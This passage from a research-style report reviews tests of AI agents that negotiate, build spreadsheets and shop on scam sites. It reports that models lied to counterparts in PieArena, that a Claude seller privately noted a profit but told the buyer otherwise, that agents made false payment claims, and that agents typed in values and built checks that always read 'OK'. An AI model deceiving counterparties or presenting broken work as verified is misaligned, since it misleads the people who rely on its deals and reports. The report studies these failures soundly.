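Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. In 28 coin flips, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

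"Didn't notice" may be slightly too strong, because people ranked whole bundles of goods. Someone could notice a worse price and still prefer the market in which they got the snowboard. On the other hand, these participants saw all four results before they answered, while a real customer sees only one. In that position, the bike's owner could not have known about the other $27.

People's instructions to their agents about how to bargain made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for that. The result was similar in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model mattered more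 than the instructions.

The sequel also found that agents didn't know enough about what the people they represented wanted, which better bargaining can't fix. After a five-minute chat with a person, an agent predicted which of two books that person would prefer and was right 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic finds this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but guessing would give 50 per cent. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about people's preferences.

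### Trading one term for another

So far one side's gain has been the other's loss, but contracts usually have several terms, and both parties can gain if they care about different ones. Suppose the warehouse now wants a regular supply of pallets. The supplier's standard offer is delivery in five days and payment within 60 days. Delivery in two days would be worth €900 a year to the warehouse and cost the supplier €200. Payment within 15 days would be worth €600 to the supplier, which is short of cash, and cost the warehouse €100.

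| Delivery | Payment | Warehouse | Supplier | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 60 days | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 2 days | 60 days | +€900 | −€200 | +€700 |
| 5 days | 15 days | −€100 | +€600 | +€500 |
| Halfway | Halfway | +€400 | +€200 | +€600 |
| 2 days | 15 days | +€800 | +€400 | +€1,200 |

If each side gives way completely on the term it cares less about, they gain €1,200 together. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. Meeting halfway on both terms looks fair and leaves both sides better off than the standard offer, but it captures only half of the possible gain (assuming that half a concession is worth half as much). An agent that has learned to split the difference on prices will make this mistake and report the deal as a success.

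To find the better deal, each agent has to learn what the other side values, but neither can see the other's column. The warehouse's agent could ask whether earlier payment would help. The supplier's agent might answer truthfully, or it might try to get a higher price for fast delivery by claiming that it would cost €800.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cases from an MBA negotiation course. In one case, a candidate and an employer settle the terms of a job. The researchers compared 23 pairs of students, who negotiated the case at the end of their course, with pairs made up of two copies of the same model. On a scale where higher means more joint gain, the students averaged 0.874, GPT-5 0.960 and GPT-5.2 0.924. But Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800, GPT-4.1 0.805 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754, all significantly worse than the students.

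The researchers then added software that made the model plan each round and track what the counterpart seemed to want. Opus rose to 0.903 and GPT-4.1 to 0.895, while GPT-5, which had little room to improve, barely changed. With this software, no model did significantly worse than the students. This suggests that the weaker models could make the trades once they were prompted to look for them.

Joint gain is only part of a good negotiation, since a pair can create €1,200 and one side can take nearly all of it. The researchers therefore also had students negotiate against models, over the price of a property in 89 completed sessions and over another job offer in 55. They report that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students, who had just been coached on offers of this kind, and call this "AGI-level performance". A few classroom cases are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The cases also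 come from standard teaching material, and both models and students may have read discussions of them.

*PieArena* also found that Gemini 3 Pro lied about 40 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 about 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 per cent, while xAI's models lied much less often. A purchasing manager might well accept a slightly worse deal rather than use an agent that lies to a supplier the firm needs next year.

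### Friendly agents and ruthless ones

The final round of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition also went beyond price, covering rental and job contracts as well as the sale of a chair. Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to win, according to MIT Sloan. GPT-4.5 scored every entrant's prompt for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs).

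Warm agents did better on average because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. As a hypothetical example, an agent that closes 90 per cent of its negotiations at 45 points averages 40.5, while one that closes 60 per cent at 60 points averages 36.

GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which carries MIT's announcement, gives examples of both kinds. An agent called The Art of the Deal was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and its counterparts often walked away. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible, and it did well on nearly everything. Before negotiating, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out how much each issue mattered and set the point at which it would walk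 away, a comparison the losing coffee sellers failed to make.

Warmth may not have caused the better results, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. The findings do fit the Yale results if warmth is treated as separate from giving in. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly and did badly, whereas Therapist 2.0 was pleasant and greedy.

The MIT results are harder to reconcile with Project Deal, where instructions hardly mattered. But Anthropic's participants mostly gave a line or two about tone in an interview that took less than ten minutes, while MIT's entrants spent days refining a strategy. A procedure for setting a walk-away point gives a model something to act on, unlike an instruction to "negotiate hard."

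### Why the same model can look skilled and hopeless

The buyers that Microsoft Research tested scored near zero and bargained much worse than the agents in any of these experiments. In 95 per cent of tasks, GPT-4.1 got a poor result and neither gathered information nor argued for its user. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash followed a reasonable process but still got a poor result in roughly 90 per cent of tasks. The same models did far better at scheduling. Gemini 3 Flash combined a good process with a good result in 90 per cent of scheduling tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 63 per cent.

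Yet GPT-4.1 captured 34.1 per cent of the gains as a buyer in the Yale experiment. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents a long prompt with expert advice on opening offers and concessions, let them look up past prices, and required them to calculate what a deal was worth before accepting it. Microsoft's basic prompt described only the role and the tools. A second version told the agent to consult every source and push for the best outcome, which raised GPT-5.4's marketplace score by 0.12 but hardly helped GPT-4.1. The sellers also differed, since Microsoft used the newer Gemini 3 Flash for all of them.

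Any of these differences might explain the gap. Running GPT-4.1 with both prompts against the same seller would separate their effects and cost very little.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about half of the gains as a buyer in *Used Car Salesbots?* and almost none at Microsoft, but this even sharper contrast is misleading because the model was bargaining with itself in the first study. When a model plays both sides, one copy's loss is the other's gain, so the two shares have to average about half, however well or badly it bargains. Self-play can show the effect of information, as it did for the rice, but not that a model bargains well.

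o3's record also depends on who ran the test. It closed more deals than any other model at Yale, in both roles, but as a seller in the experiment with five budgets its deal rate was below average at every budget level. Both groups agree that it gets good prices. A firm choosing an agent by how reliably it closes deals would have reached opposite conclusions from the two papers.

### What the tests varied

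Researchers can reveal an agent's brittleness only by changing the situation they test it in. Repeating one case many times shows how precisely they have measured its performance on that case.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Product, budget, both models | The instructions |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Product, both limits, both models | The instructions, price as the main term |
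| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Who knew whose limit | Ten cheap goods, each model against itself |
| Anthropic (Project Deal) | The model acting for each person | The people and their belongings |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Both agents' prompts, type of contract | Three scenarios in the final |
| *PieArena* | Model, case, planning software | A handful of classroom cases |
| Microsoft Research | Task, prompt, honest or hostile counterpart | The counterpart's model |

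The 0.960 for GPT-5 comes from running one job offer 20 times, so it is good evidence about that offer but not necessarily about others. The Yale listings are more varied. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 17 per cent of the gains when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30 per cent when it was in the highest, where the zone of possible agreement tended to be wider. o3 captured between 44 and 50 per cent throughout. Testing Flash only on expensive goods would therefore have overstated its ability.

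Tests also differ in whether walking away is ever the right choice. Microsoft's tasks and the rice-and-tuna games always allowed a good deal, so the deal rates of 97.5 per cent or more in those games don't show whether the agents would have refused a bad one. *PieArena* screened its candidates with a case where no deal was possible, and dropped models that couldn't reliably walk away. That is sensible for a ranking of negotiators, but the ranking therefore leaves out some of the agents most likely to lose their principals' money.

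### Supplier contracts outside the laboratory

The GlobeNewswire announcement also mentions the supplier deals at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone. Vaccaro and colleagues add that Walmart's platform handles negotiations too numerous for its staff to take on individually, and that agents have begun to negotiate legal contracts with one another. Both statements are background to an experiment on something else, and are evidence that firms use such agents but not that the agents get good terms.

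An independent test would need someone other than the firm or its software vendor to compare similar suppliers with and without the agent. It would also have to follow the contracts for a year or two, because a supplier pressed too hard may deliver late or decline to renew. Companies would most likely publish the number of signed deals and the average discount, but those figures wouldn't show these problems or identify deals that should never have been made.

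The independent evidence, from Yale, MIT and the other universities, comes from simulations. Project Deal and Project Swap involved real goods and real people, but Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff. Neither kind of evidence transfers easily to a contract worth millions or shows much about how well agents draft contracts. *PieArena* comes closest to testing drafting, with a licensing case in which some payments depend on whether a product wins approval, but it scores only the terms that the parties enter in a fixed form.

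A real contract has to put those terms into words. In the pallet example, "payment within 15 days" could mean 15 days from delivery or 15 days from the invoice. If the supplier sends its invoices at the end of the month, the two deadlines can be four weeks apart. An agent could agree on the right trade and still lose part of it through ambiguous wording.

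## Errors in spreadsheets that agents build

Agents now answer most short spreadsheet questions correctly, but they do much worse on whole workbooks, and many of their mistakes are hard to see. A wrong formula can stay in a workbook until somebody relies on the result, because there is no other party to object, as there is when two firms read a payment clause differently.

### How an agent reads and edits a workbook

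*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test based on business workbooks, describes a typical setup. Each model had up to 50 turns and three tools: one to run commands, one to display the contents of a sheet, and one to submit the finished file. After looking through the sheets, the model wrote and ran a short program to change the cells. The instructions recommended checking the output before submitting it.

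A person who opens the same file sees borders, colours and currency signs. The model gets cell addresses and contents as text, or has a program load them. It must then work out where each table begins, what the headers mean and what units the numbers are in. Some common features make this harder:

| Feature | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Merged cells | A heading "2026" spans four quarters, but the file stores it only in the first, so a program finds three columns without a year |
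| Several tables on one sheet | A program treats them as one table and adds figures from the second to the first |
| Hidden rows | A total includes cancelled orders that the user cannot see |
| Mixed units | A program adds thousands of euros to single euros |
| Renamed column | A program looks for "Revenue" and stops, or the agent guesses and picks "Gross sales" |

These examples follow from how common software reads workbook files, and they don't show how often agents fail on them. The renamed column does the least harm if the program stops, because the agent gets an error message. If the agent guesses instead, it continues working with the wrong figures.

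In one *SpreadsheetBench 2* task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells in a banking workbook. It wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but they pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1 per cent of the required cells were correct. Across Opus's failed tasks, the two most common causes were looking at too little of the workbook and choosing the wrong cells to change. Claude Code, another Anthropic product, classified the failures, so the exact share due to each cause is somewhat uncertain.

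Most early tests couldn't reveal this weakness. *SheetBrain* (2025) criticises them for using small, tidy tables, and offers 69 harder cases that include complex layouts and several tables. *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that checks its reading of the layout before it calculates anything. The agent scored 38.16 per cent on a public test, compared with 35.27 per cent for ChatGPT Agent. The two agents differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the gap.

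### Adding euros to yen

Suppose a sales sheet lists one payment of 1,000 euros and another of 100,000 yen. Both currencies are real, unlike the credits a swindler might invent. In Excel, the € and ¥ signs often belong to a cell's format, while the cell itself stores only a number. A program that reads the stored values and adds them gets 101,000, which is correct arithmetic but not an amount of any currency. At assumed rates of $1.10 per euro and $0.007 per yen, the payments are worth:

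1,000 × 1.10 + 100,000 × 0.007 = 1,100 + 700 = $1,800

If the agent labels the 101,000 as dollars, it overstates sales by a factor of 56, and somebody will probably notice. Adding euros to dollars is more dangerous because few people would question the total. A thousand of each adds up to 2,000 instead of $2,100, which is only 5 per cent too low.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes tasks in which experts planted unit errors in large workbooks. The instructions didn't say what was wrong or where, so the models had to find the errors before fixing them. Claude Opus 4.6 got 45.0 per cent of the affected cells right, GPT-5.2 got 31.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20.9 per cent.

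### A total that does not move

A small workshop that repairs 100 pallets a week pays €400 for rent, €350 for wages and €250 for power. The agent can write a formula that adds the three cells, or it can add them elsewhere and type in 1,000. The two workbooks look identical until wages change:

| Weekly wages | Total from a formula | Typed-in total |
|---|---|---|
| €350 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| €500 | €1,150 | €1,000 |

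According to *MBABench* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheet work, agents inside Excel were especially prone to typing in values instead of formulas on harder tasks. In one attempt, Claude's Excel agent built an entire financial model from typed-in values.

The simplest way to find such errors is to change an input and watch the outputs. For a plain sum, a tester can change all the inputs at once, each by a different amount. If rent rises by €1, wages by €10 and power by €100, the total should rise by €111. If the total doesn't change, it is probably a typed-in number rather than a formula. A rise of €11 means the formula leaves out power, and a rise of €121 means it counts wages twice.

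The tester has to check that a total changes by the right amount. In the currency example, adding 1,000 yen should raise the total by $7, but the faulty total rises by 1,000. The tester also has to change the exchange rates in the rate table, because an agent may have written the rates into the formula, in which case the total won't change.

### From forum questions to whole workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench*, an early test by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), collected 912 questions from Excel forums and tested each solution on several workbooks with different values, so an answer typed in for one workbook rather than calculated would fail on the others. The models of the time did far worse than people.

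Scores have since risen sharply. The website of Ma and colleagues lists a top score of 70.48 per cent on the full set. On a verified subset of 400 tasks, Sigurðarson's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (2026) reports 91.25 per cent for his company's agent. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* counts 370 correct answers, 19 debatable and 11 wrong. Both companies were promoting their own products. The questions also come from public forums, so models may have seen some in training. Even so, a user with a short question about one sheet can now expect a correct answer most of the time.

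The 321 tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* use business workbooks that average 11.8 sheets, and each task requires changing an average of 593.5 cells. Except for charts, a task counts as correct only if every cell matches an expert's workbook, including the cells that the agent should leave unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 34.89 per cent, but it fully repaired only 12 per cent of the workbooks with planted errors.

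In the financial modelling tasks, Opus got 89.69 per cent of the required cells right on average but completed only 34 per cent of the workbooks without an error. The other workbooks must therefore have averaged about 84 per cent, with roughly one required cell in six wrong and no indication to the user of which ones.

The researchers concede that exact matching may reject some acceptable solutions. It can also miss errors, because they compare calculated values for only one set of inputs. An agent could apparently pass by typing in the right numbers instead of calculating them, though doing so would have failed the older test.

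*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer AI models on 101 tasks, each of which required an agent to build a financial model from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly, and a typed-in number counted as wrong even if it was correct. There were also more than a hundred other criteria, including whether the workbook still worked after large but plausible changes to its inputs, and it had to meet most of them. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 16 per cent of the tasks.

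| Test | How researchers check answers | Are inputs varied? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Cell values in several workbooks | Yes | 92.5% on the verified 400 |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Every cell against one expert workbook | No | 34.89% |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Answers by fixed rules, most other criteria by a model | As one criterion | 16% |

Many of the 84 per cent of workbooks that failed had correct answers but were difficult to reuse or review. When only the numbers were checked, the best agent got 59 per cent of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty right, and 45 per cent of the hardest. The true pass rate may be lower than 16 per cent, because the model that graded the workbooks missed about 11 per cent of the faults that human experts found in a sample.

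The falling scores across these tests don't establish brittleness, because the later tasks are also longer and graded more strictly. A better clue is Poeltl and colleagues' finding that most agents did well on standard calculations such as bond pricing, even in tasks rated hard, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as difficulty. But the agents also did well on some rule-based tasks outside finance, so clear rules may matter as much as familiar ones. To test brittleness directly, researchers could give an agent two copies of the same workbook, one with a column renamed or a few cells merged.

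### Office work and commercial tools

Other tests of office work give similar results. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports on BankerToolBench, in which agents prepared financial models, slides and memos for investment bankers. The bankers wrote about 150 grading criteria per task, and an AI model applied them. GPT-5.4 did best, with 16 per cent of its work rated a useful starting point. The bankers did not consider any model's work ready for a client.

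GPT-5.4's pass rate fell only from 16 to 13 per cent when the researchers required it to succeed in all three runs of the same task. If each run had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, it would pass all three less than 1 per cent of the time. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. Rerunning a failed task may help occasionally, but it is a poor substitute for checking the work.

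In *Putting AI To The Test*, the consultancy Ankura gave five commercial tools the same prompts for three financial models of a fictional retailer. The tools produced each model within ten minutes, but none was ready for use, and all had faulty formulas or an incomplete or inconsistent structure. Unlike a real user, Ankura didn't follow up to ask for corrections. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in a University of California, Berkeley benchmark, but the benchmark covers work in general and provides little evidence about spreadsheets.

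### Wrong answers that look finished

An error is silent if the workbook gives no sign of it. Poeltl and colleagues don't count silent errors directly, but they sorted every attempt with a wrong answer by its main cause:

| Main cause | Share of attempts with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% |
| Faulty implementation | 11% |
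| Missing sense check | 2% |

The delivery and technical failures left blank answer cells or formulas that produced error messages, which a user would probably notice. The other 85 per cent is a rough upper limit on the share of errors that would go unnoticed, because a careful reader would catch some of those too. In one workbook, for example, the share of customers who used a product rose past 100 per cent, which made the market look about 50 times too large.

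Better models make fewer technical mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors is silent. Misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85 per cent of the wrong attempts by Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52 per cent for the other agents. A firm that upgrades its model may therefore find fewer errors partly because the remaining ones are harder to spot.

Testing a spreadsheet by changing an input won't reveal that the agent misread an instruction. Some agents' spreadsheets counted the full monthly salary twice a month, so an employee on €3,000 a month appeared to cost €72,000 a year instead of €36,000. If a tester raises the salary to €3,100, the yearly cost rises to €74,400, and the formula seems to work. To find the mistake, someone has to check the instructions or the employment contract.

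The hardest errors to spot can involve figures that are correct in themselves. One task required agents to build a daily ten-year model of a company and use it to answer 130 questions. Seven agents gave a balance of 933.6 million instead of the requested movement in cash, which was 26.4 million. Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answered every question correctly. It still failed the task because it had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year period, and its spreadsheet model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

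Most agents add a sheet of automatic checks, but these can give false reassurance. Grok 4.6 built a summary cell that showed "OK" whenever no check showed "FAIL". A broken check shows an error instead of "FAIL", so the summary still showed "OK". Dozens of workbooks from several agents had this fault. A safer formula would count the checks that show "OK" and compare that count with the total.

A check can also run correctly and still be useless. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Comparing the forecast with a figure from outside the workbook, such as a competitor's growth, would have been a more useful check.

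### A fair comparison with people

People also make expensive spreadsheet errors. When Barclays bought assets from Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet and a junior associate's mistake led the bank to buy 179 more than it intended, according to Poeltl and colleagues.

A perfect workbook is a demanding standard for anybody. Suppose a person gets each cell right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent. The chance of completing 594 cells without a mistake is:

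0.999⁵⁹⁴ ≈ 0.55

This careful person would fail to meet *SpreadsheetBench 2*'s standard on nearly half of such workbooks. Real errors cluster because people copy one formula across many cells, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

Human experts also made mistakes when preparing the tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, and 96 of the 321 released tasks needed repairs after other experts reviewed them. This isn't a human error rate, because some of the problems were unclear instructions rather than wrong figures, but it does show how much professionals rely on a second person to check their work.

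Poeltl and colleagues don't give a pass rate for people because, they argue, it would depend on the people's experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the 16 per cent whether agents are less reliable than the analysts they might replace. A fair test would give analysts and agents the same files and the same kind of review, and include the reviewer's time in the cost of both.

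### Losses without an opponent

A workbook can contain errors even when everyone involved is honest, whereas the bargaining failures often involved a counterpart who pushed, lied or at least wanted a better price. The customer who paid in yen did nothing unusual, and security measures against manipulation would not have corrected the total.

A bad workbook is also harder to recognise than a bad offer. A seller can compare each offer with its reservation price before accepting, but someone who commissions a forecast usually has no correct answer to check it against, because they needed the workbook to find one.

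The typed-in total can cause a loss long after the agent has finished. At first the workshop's costs are €1,000 a week for 100 pallets, or €10 each, so its selling agent takes €10 as the reservation price. Three months later wages rise to €500 and each pallet costs €11.50, but the workbook still shows €10. When a customer offers €11, the selling agent correctly compares the offer with its limit and accepts. The workshop loses 50 cents on every pallet, or €1,300 over the next six months, and may not notice until somebody compares the workbook with the bank account.

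## Why capable models accept what they could reject

The workshop's selling agent lost money because its workbook showed an old cost. The sellers in the coffee market had the correct cost and still sometimes accepted less, so something other than bad data must explain their losses.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Huang and colleagues blame a gap in training that runs through three stages. The text a model learns from mostly records tricks that work on people. Human judgements about what counts as a threat then guide its later training. Finally, red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try the attacks they can imagine. All three stages can therefore miss a tactic that would fool almost nobody. Huang and colleagues compare this to neural networks that make confident predictions about inputs resembling random noise. If they are right, an absurd reason should get a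 selling agent to accept a price that it refuses when the buyer gives an ordinary reason or none.

Another possibility is that developers train models to be helpful, so an agent goes along with whatever the other side tells it instead of rejecting it. If so, agents should also give way to ordinary requests, and should resist better when their principal makes checking part of the job.

An agent may also have no trusted record outside the conversation, so it treats claims in the chat as facts. Access to a ledger should then prevent losses, but only when the deal depends on whether the claim is true. A ledger would hardly have helped the coffee sellers, who already had the number they needed.

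Or the model may notice the problem but act as if it hadn't. Such a model would recognise the trick if asked about it directly, and its written reasoning would sometimes contain a doubt just before it accepted. This describes the failure more than it explains it, since the doubt might have no effect because the model is trying to be helpful. One bad sale may fit several of these explanations.

### Old frauds still work

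The gap in training does not seem to be the full explanation, because agents also fall for frauds that have fooled people for years. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment schemes and lenders that want a fee in advance. They gave agents ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, and made sure a decisive warning sign appeared before the agent could pay or hand over data. Six models completed the fraudulent transaction in 11 to 35 per cent of runs, with GPT-5.6 Luna the lowest and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the highest.

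One site demanded 200 roubles before it would release a bonus of 100 roubles. The agent restated both sums correctly and then paid. The user would have lost 100 roubles even if the site had been honest, so the agent could have refused without knowing anything about fraud.

These frauds appear in consumer warnings and news reports, so models have almost certainly read about them. A narrower version of the training-gap explanation could still be true. Agents fell for investment fraud in 34 per cent of runs and for shops that never deliver in 31 per cent, but for attempts to steal login details in only 7 per cent. Developers may have trained their models harder to protect passwords than to question investments. That gap in training would have a cause other than the tactics failing on people.

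The original hypothesis fits the coffee results but remains untested without a comparison of absurd and ordinary reasons for the same price.

### Whom the agent is trying to help

After the first phase of its office shop, Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. After the second phase, the company suspected that this training caused many of the problems, because the models made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This caution is appropriate, since Anthropic never ran the shop with a model that lacked this training.

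Much of what happened, including Seymour Cash's leniency, fits the diagnosis that the agents were too eager to please. But an unfriendly agent could also quote prices without checking its costs, and an agent that was simply eager to please would have ordered the Irn-Bru.

The diagnosis also leaves open whom the agent is trying to help. In the shop, the customers asked for the favours, but on a scam website the user who wants the task done is not the swindler who profits from it. In Wu and colleagues' test, deceived agents that had expressed a concern cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead about 90 per cent of the time. Some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. In most runs where agents caught the scam, they argued that the user's request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite choices.

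Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its action. Their experiment with a warning is better evidence. They added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across 1,131 matched pairs of runs with three models, agents were deceived in about a quarter of runs without the warning. Adding it lowered that rate by 24 percentage points, which eliminated nearly all of the failures.

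The warning reduced these failures without retraining the models or giving them a new record to consult, which is evidence against a training gap or a missing record as the main cause. The result is consistent with models accepting too much because they are ready to help, since the warning made checking part of what the user wanted. The warning may also have made agents suspicious of everything. In the main test, nearly half of the runs that counted as detecting a scam ended before the decisive evidence appeared. But the warning reduced completed tasks on honest websites by only 3 points, so general suspicion probably isn't the full explanation.

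Wu and colleagues also checked whether agents were careless because they thought the payments weren't real. Telling them that payments were real and irreversible lowered deception by only 1 point.

### Records that agents do not use

Some agents, including the slightly credulous bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, had no way to check what they heard. No version of the games included a reliable record, so the results can't show whether one would have helped.

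In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller noted privately that an offer would earn it a profit but told the buyer the opposite. The buyer, GPT-5.1, then treated the false claim as fact when explaining its own decision. In another test, Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, and a safeguard had to block the trade. Looking something up would not have helped in that test, because the agent already knew its own value or cost.

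Agents also neglect records they do have. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on a simulated economy in which agents made 137 false claims about payments, every one of which a banking ledger could have disproved. Of these claims, 73 per cent came within a simulated day of a valid reading of the ledger. The result shows that access to a record is not enough to keep an agent's statements consistent with it. It doesn't show how often a ledger stops fraud, because these agents were making false claims rather than believing them.

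Models showed the same neglect on the scam websites. Wu and colleagues allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other sites, but neither did in 100 runs. Of the 492 runs in the main test where the model was deceived, only 13 included a visit to an "about", terms, reviews or contact page after the warning sign appeared.

An agent that does consult data may be swayed by its appearance. For *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers asked questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as who would win a match, and recorded how often agents committed to an answer:

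| What the agent saw | Committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 24.5% |
| A panel of real data | 37.6% |
| The panel with its technical indicators made up | 38.3% |
| A panel made up entirely | 36.8% |

The invented panel influenced the agents about as much as the real one, so a ledger may not help an agent that gives a convincing forgery as much weight as the real thing.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tentatively concludes that verification outside the agent made negotiations more predictable without much improving their average result. That predictability could still be valuable to a firm that mainly wants to avoid a rare disaster.

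### Doubts that change the action and doubts that don't

Wu and colleagues found that in 220 of the 492 deceived runs (45 per cent), the agent named a risk specific to the website before going ahead. One agent questioned sending a private owner a $150 deposit that the site said would not count towards the rent, then sent it anyway. Similarly, in the Christmas shopping test, models bought many of the fakes they had called suspicious.

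When Wu and colleagues asked the agents directly whether a website was a scam, the agents identified 97 per cent of the scams, including 95 per cent of those that had deceived them. An inability to recognise scams is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. But a direct question invites suspicion, and an agent that recognises a scam when asked may not consider the possibility while booking a flat.

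Doubt does sometimes stop an agent. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 runs that involved a payment (23 per cent), but in only 3 of 360 that involved a request for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. So models can refuse when they have doubts, and they do so much more reliably when the request is for private details than when it is for money. A user who asks an agent to buy something has agreed to some payment, so an odd payment may be easier to excuse than a request for a password.

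1Password reports a case that seems to conflict with this. In it, a leading model opened a phishing link and typed a real password into the attacker's page ten seconds after being asked to check an inbox. A single case from a company that sells password-management software is weaker evidence than 360 runs, but it suggests that the low rate may not hold for email.

Models show a similar pattern when they play the scammer. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes tests in which models played a seller running an advance-fee scam. When the model stayed in role, the buyer paid in 48 per cent of conversations where the model had recognised the scam and in 85 per cent of those where its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition. Recognition seems to have made payment less likely, but in 133 conversations the model recognised the scam and took the money anyway. One Claude Sonnet model reassured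 itself that it intended to deliver, although it had no goods.

Models also fail to act on what they know in settings where nobody is lying. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier. Every week, each model placed an order and wrote down what it thought was happening. The models named 84 to 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week.

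Deb and Krishnan then scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 matches a statistical policy that sees the same data as the models. The policy also knows the simulation's exact probabilities, which the models don't. The models scored between −0.23 and 0.62. Two of the four did worse than the simple rule, and those two named problems slightly faster than the others.

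The agents seem to have overreacted. Flying in a unit cost $15 and missing a sale cost $20, so if a spare unit is worth nothing, air freight pays only when the chance of needing the unit is above 75 per cent. An agent can be right that the port is congested and still waste money on air freight. Making agents act on every doubt would therefore cause losses too, which for a shop would mean refused customers.

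### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing test would use a claim whose truth determines whether the deal is good. For example, a seller could have beans it values at $40, and a buyer could claim to have already paid $60 for them. In one version, the buyer says it paid by bank transfer, and in the other, by "tidal credit" from a bank on the Moon. No payment has arrived in either version. Half of the sellers can open a ledger that shows the payment is missing, and the software records whether they do. Some also get a one-sentence warning from their principal.

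| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A gap in training | The Moon bank succeeds more often than the ordinary transfer |
| A readiness to help | Both claims succeed, and the warning prevents most of the losses |
| No trusted record | Both claims succeed without the ledger and fail with it |
| Doubt without effect | The seller notes that the money is missing and ships the beans |

A sensible seller would trust the Moon bank less, so if it worked better, that would be strong evidence for Huang and colleagues' explanation. The results could also show that several explanations are partly right, for example if the ledger stopped the ordinary lie but not the absurd one.

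The main obstacle is that capable models rarely fail. Researchers would need about 3,000 games for each version to tell a loss rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent with reasonable confidence. That is feasible in a simulated market, but it means they can't draw conclusions from a few transcripts.

### Training a buyer to care about the price

If training for helpfulness makes agents poor bargainers, training them for profit should make them better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Here the model haggled as a buyer over 802 real products, and software calculated the reward from the final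 price:

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer gets a reward of 1 for paying exactly the seller's cost, 0 for paying its full budget and 0 for no deal. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. The seller is an untrained copy of the buyer's model, and software stops it from selling below cost. When the budget is below the seller's cost, every possible deal scores below zero, so the buyer learns to walk away.

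In one test, the model had a budget of $56 to buy a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10 and paid $30, for a reward of about 0.79.

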